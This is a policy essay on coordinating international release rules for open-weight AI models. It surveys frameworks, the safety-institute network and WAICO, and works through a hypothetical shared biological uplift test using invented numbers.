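Anthropic's framework covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. They would have to publish test results and engage an independent evaluator. Because developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign them at random.

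The framework also sets out options for stopping a dangerous model. An agency could fine the developer, block its next models or, in extreme cases, order the developer to restrict a model already in use. To limit abuse of these powers, the agency might have to go to court, and it would have to treat equally capable models alike.

Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the US government and encourages others to adapt it to their own powers and capacity. A country using it for open weights would need to change more than the legal details. One ground for intervention is that a model poses a significant catastrophic risk "even taking active safeguards into account". That test is reasonable for a hosted service, but for published weights the regulator should assess the model with its safeguards removed. The revenue and spending thresholds could also exempt a small company that releases a very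 dangerous model for free.

If each government adapted the framework separately, they could pass similar laws with different thresholds for passing. The framework is a useful template, but to make it a common core, governments would also have to agree on which parts none of them may change.

### Where negotiations stood in December 2026

#### The network of AI safety institutes

The most developed work on common tests comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the group changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the UK became its coordinator.

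AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It recommends that evaluators use the same scoring criteria for every model, but lets them adapt their prompts to find out the most a model can do.

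The guidance is a sensible start, but it leaves out most of what a release rule for open weights would need. It does not cover attempts to defeat safeguards, tests of AI agents, or studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. The network plans to work on agents next. The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results, so two members could follow it exactly and still disagree about whether a model was safe to publish.

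The institutes also have different powers and priorities. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) warns that the British institute's early access to models, which depends on companies' goodwill, has been under threat. Germany decided in June to create an institute that will work towards common standards. But *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) notes that the government had yet to settle many basic questions, including what happens when the institute's researchers find a serious risk.

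#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main initiative is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Senegal and South Africa, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to add many more members, mostly from the Global South.

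WAICO's purpose is to narrow the gap in AI between rich and poor countries. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, with access to models in place of loans. China has also outlined plans for about 5,000 training opportunities through regional forums. For a government with few AI specialists, this is a more tangible offer than a guide to evaluation methods. But a country can gain skills and models from WAICO without accepting any limit on what its developers publish.

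#### Models that carry their makers' rules

Some Chinese scholars expect common rules to spread along with the models. Cheung and Wang describe an article in which Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei argue that countries receiving open-weight models as a public good will "naturally accept" the accompanying technical standards and governance norms. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules alone.

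A government that builds its services on Alibaba's Qwen will train its engineers on Qwen's tools and may copy Chinese methods of testing the model. American models can spread American assumptions in the same way.

But the evidence mostly shows that people adopt the models, which is different from adopting the rules. Singapore based a recent national model on Qwen and still belongs to the network that includes the United States and Britain. Perplexity removed much of the Chinese censorship from DeepSeek's R1 with ordinary fine-tuning. Open weights are therefore a weaker way to export rules than a hosted service, whose provider keeps control of the model. If some rules do spread this way, the receiving countries will have had no part in writing them.

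#### The Manchester Compact and the US–Chinese dialogue

The UK wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 is a promising forum because it includes the United States, China, the EU, India and Brazil. However, its declarations are not legally binding, and members could agree to independent checks without accepting the results of checks done in other countries.

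The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's three-day visit to the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*). This was progress after a summer in which AI summits had revealed a "widening US-China divide", according to the title of a Brookings Institution briefing. There is no sign so far that the dialogue has produced a common test or release rule.

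Countries might find it easier to agree first on a test than on a treaty. In a statement published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, experts at a December 2024 workshop called for evaluations of open models that people could trust "even between countries with strained relationships". They also noted that countries understand words such as "safety" and "security" differently. Those differences would matter less for a test than for a treaty.

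### One allocation worked through

Suppose a Brazilian company wants to publish a model that can answer detailed questions about virology. Suppose also that countries have agreed to use the same biological test and accept its result, keep their own lists of unlawful content, and recognise each other's accredited researchers. The numbers below are invented.

#### The shared biological test

One laboratory in China and one in the United States receive the same model file and compare hashes to confirm that their copies match. They remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning. Then they give 400 people without biological training harmless laboratory tasks, as in the trial suggested earlier. Half may use only web search, and the other half may also use the model.

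| | Completed the tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| Web search and the model | 36 of 200 | 18% |

The countries have agreed that a published model may raise the success rate by no more than 10 percentage points. The increase is always measured against web search alone, so one careless release cannot loosen the limit for the next developer.

The model raised the rate by 8 points, which is below the limit of 10, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 15. A government that goes by the best estimate would approve the model, while one that wants confidence that the true effect is below 10 would refuse. The shared core therefore has to include a rule for handling uncertainty as well as the test and the limit. NAAIMES's guidance does not yet cover this kind of study or how to interpret its results.

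If the countries chose the cautious rule and the true rates were 10% and 18%, the laboratories would need about 2,300 people in each group to bring the top of the interval down to 10 points. A trial that large would be expensive, so countries have a good reason to pay for one together instead of running several small ones.

If the company used modular training, it can instead delete the virology module and repeat the original trial with new volunteers. In the new trial, 20 of 200 people succeed with web search alone and 21 of 200 with the model. The increase is half a percentage point, and the top of the interval is about 6 points, so the smaller version passes. The company can publish it, and every participating country accepts the report.

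The laboratories should publish their methods and results but keep the most sensitive material private. Canada's AI safety institute recommends a similar balance, according to AISI. But Chinese and American scientists would both need to see the private material, or one side would have to accept the other's result without being able to check it.

#### The national list of unlawful content

The published model can write jokes about the king of Thailand and can produce Holocaust denial if someone asks persistently. Neither fact affects the biological result. Thailand and Germany enter their restrictions in a public register, much as states notify ICAO of their differences from its standards. A Thai or German company that offers the model as a chatbot adds a filter for its own country's law.

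People who run the model privately can still avoid both filters. This weakens Thailand's control, but building the Thai rule into the weights would impose it on Germany and Brazil too.

Countries should not be able to register a difference from the biological limit, because a looser limit in Brazil, for example, would endanger people in every country. Aviation can tolerate weaker national rules because other countries can turn the aircraft away.

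#### Recognition of accredited researchers

The company keeps the full version, with the virology module, on guarded computers in Brazil. A vaccine researcher in Kenya wants to use it. Kenya has accredited her after checking her identity, employer and purpose, and Brazil accepts the accreditation because Kenya's checks meet an agreed minimum. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention treats pilots' licences the same way.

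Brazil has to trust Kenya's checks, and one careless country could admit the wrong person on behalf of all the others. Accrediting bodies could assess each other, as the laboratories in the CB scheme do, and other countries could suspend recognition of one that fell short. To limit the risk of leaks, accreditation should give access only to the guarded computers, not to a copy of the file.

The United States might still deny researchers from certain countries access to computers on its territory, as it does with listed pathogens, and it could register this exclusion as a difference. Those researchers could then apply to use the computers in Brazil.

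#### If a country stays out

If a country refused to join, the effects on the three parts would differ. Its absence would hardly affect the content lists, since each government enforces its own. Researchers there would lose recognition abroad, which gives the country a modest reason to take part. But if its developers could build a model above the biological limit, they could publish it, and the shared test would not protect anyone from it.

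The biological part could therefore start with very few members, as long as they included the countries whose developers are likely to reach the limit first, now mainly the United States and China. If both required their hosting platforms to refuse large models without a passing report, the rule would cover Hugging Face and ModelScope, where most people would look for such a model. More countries would have to join as capable models became cheaper to train.
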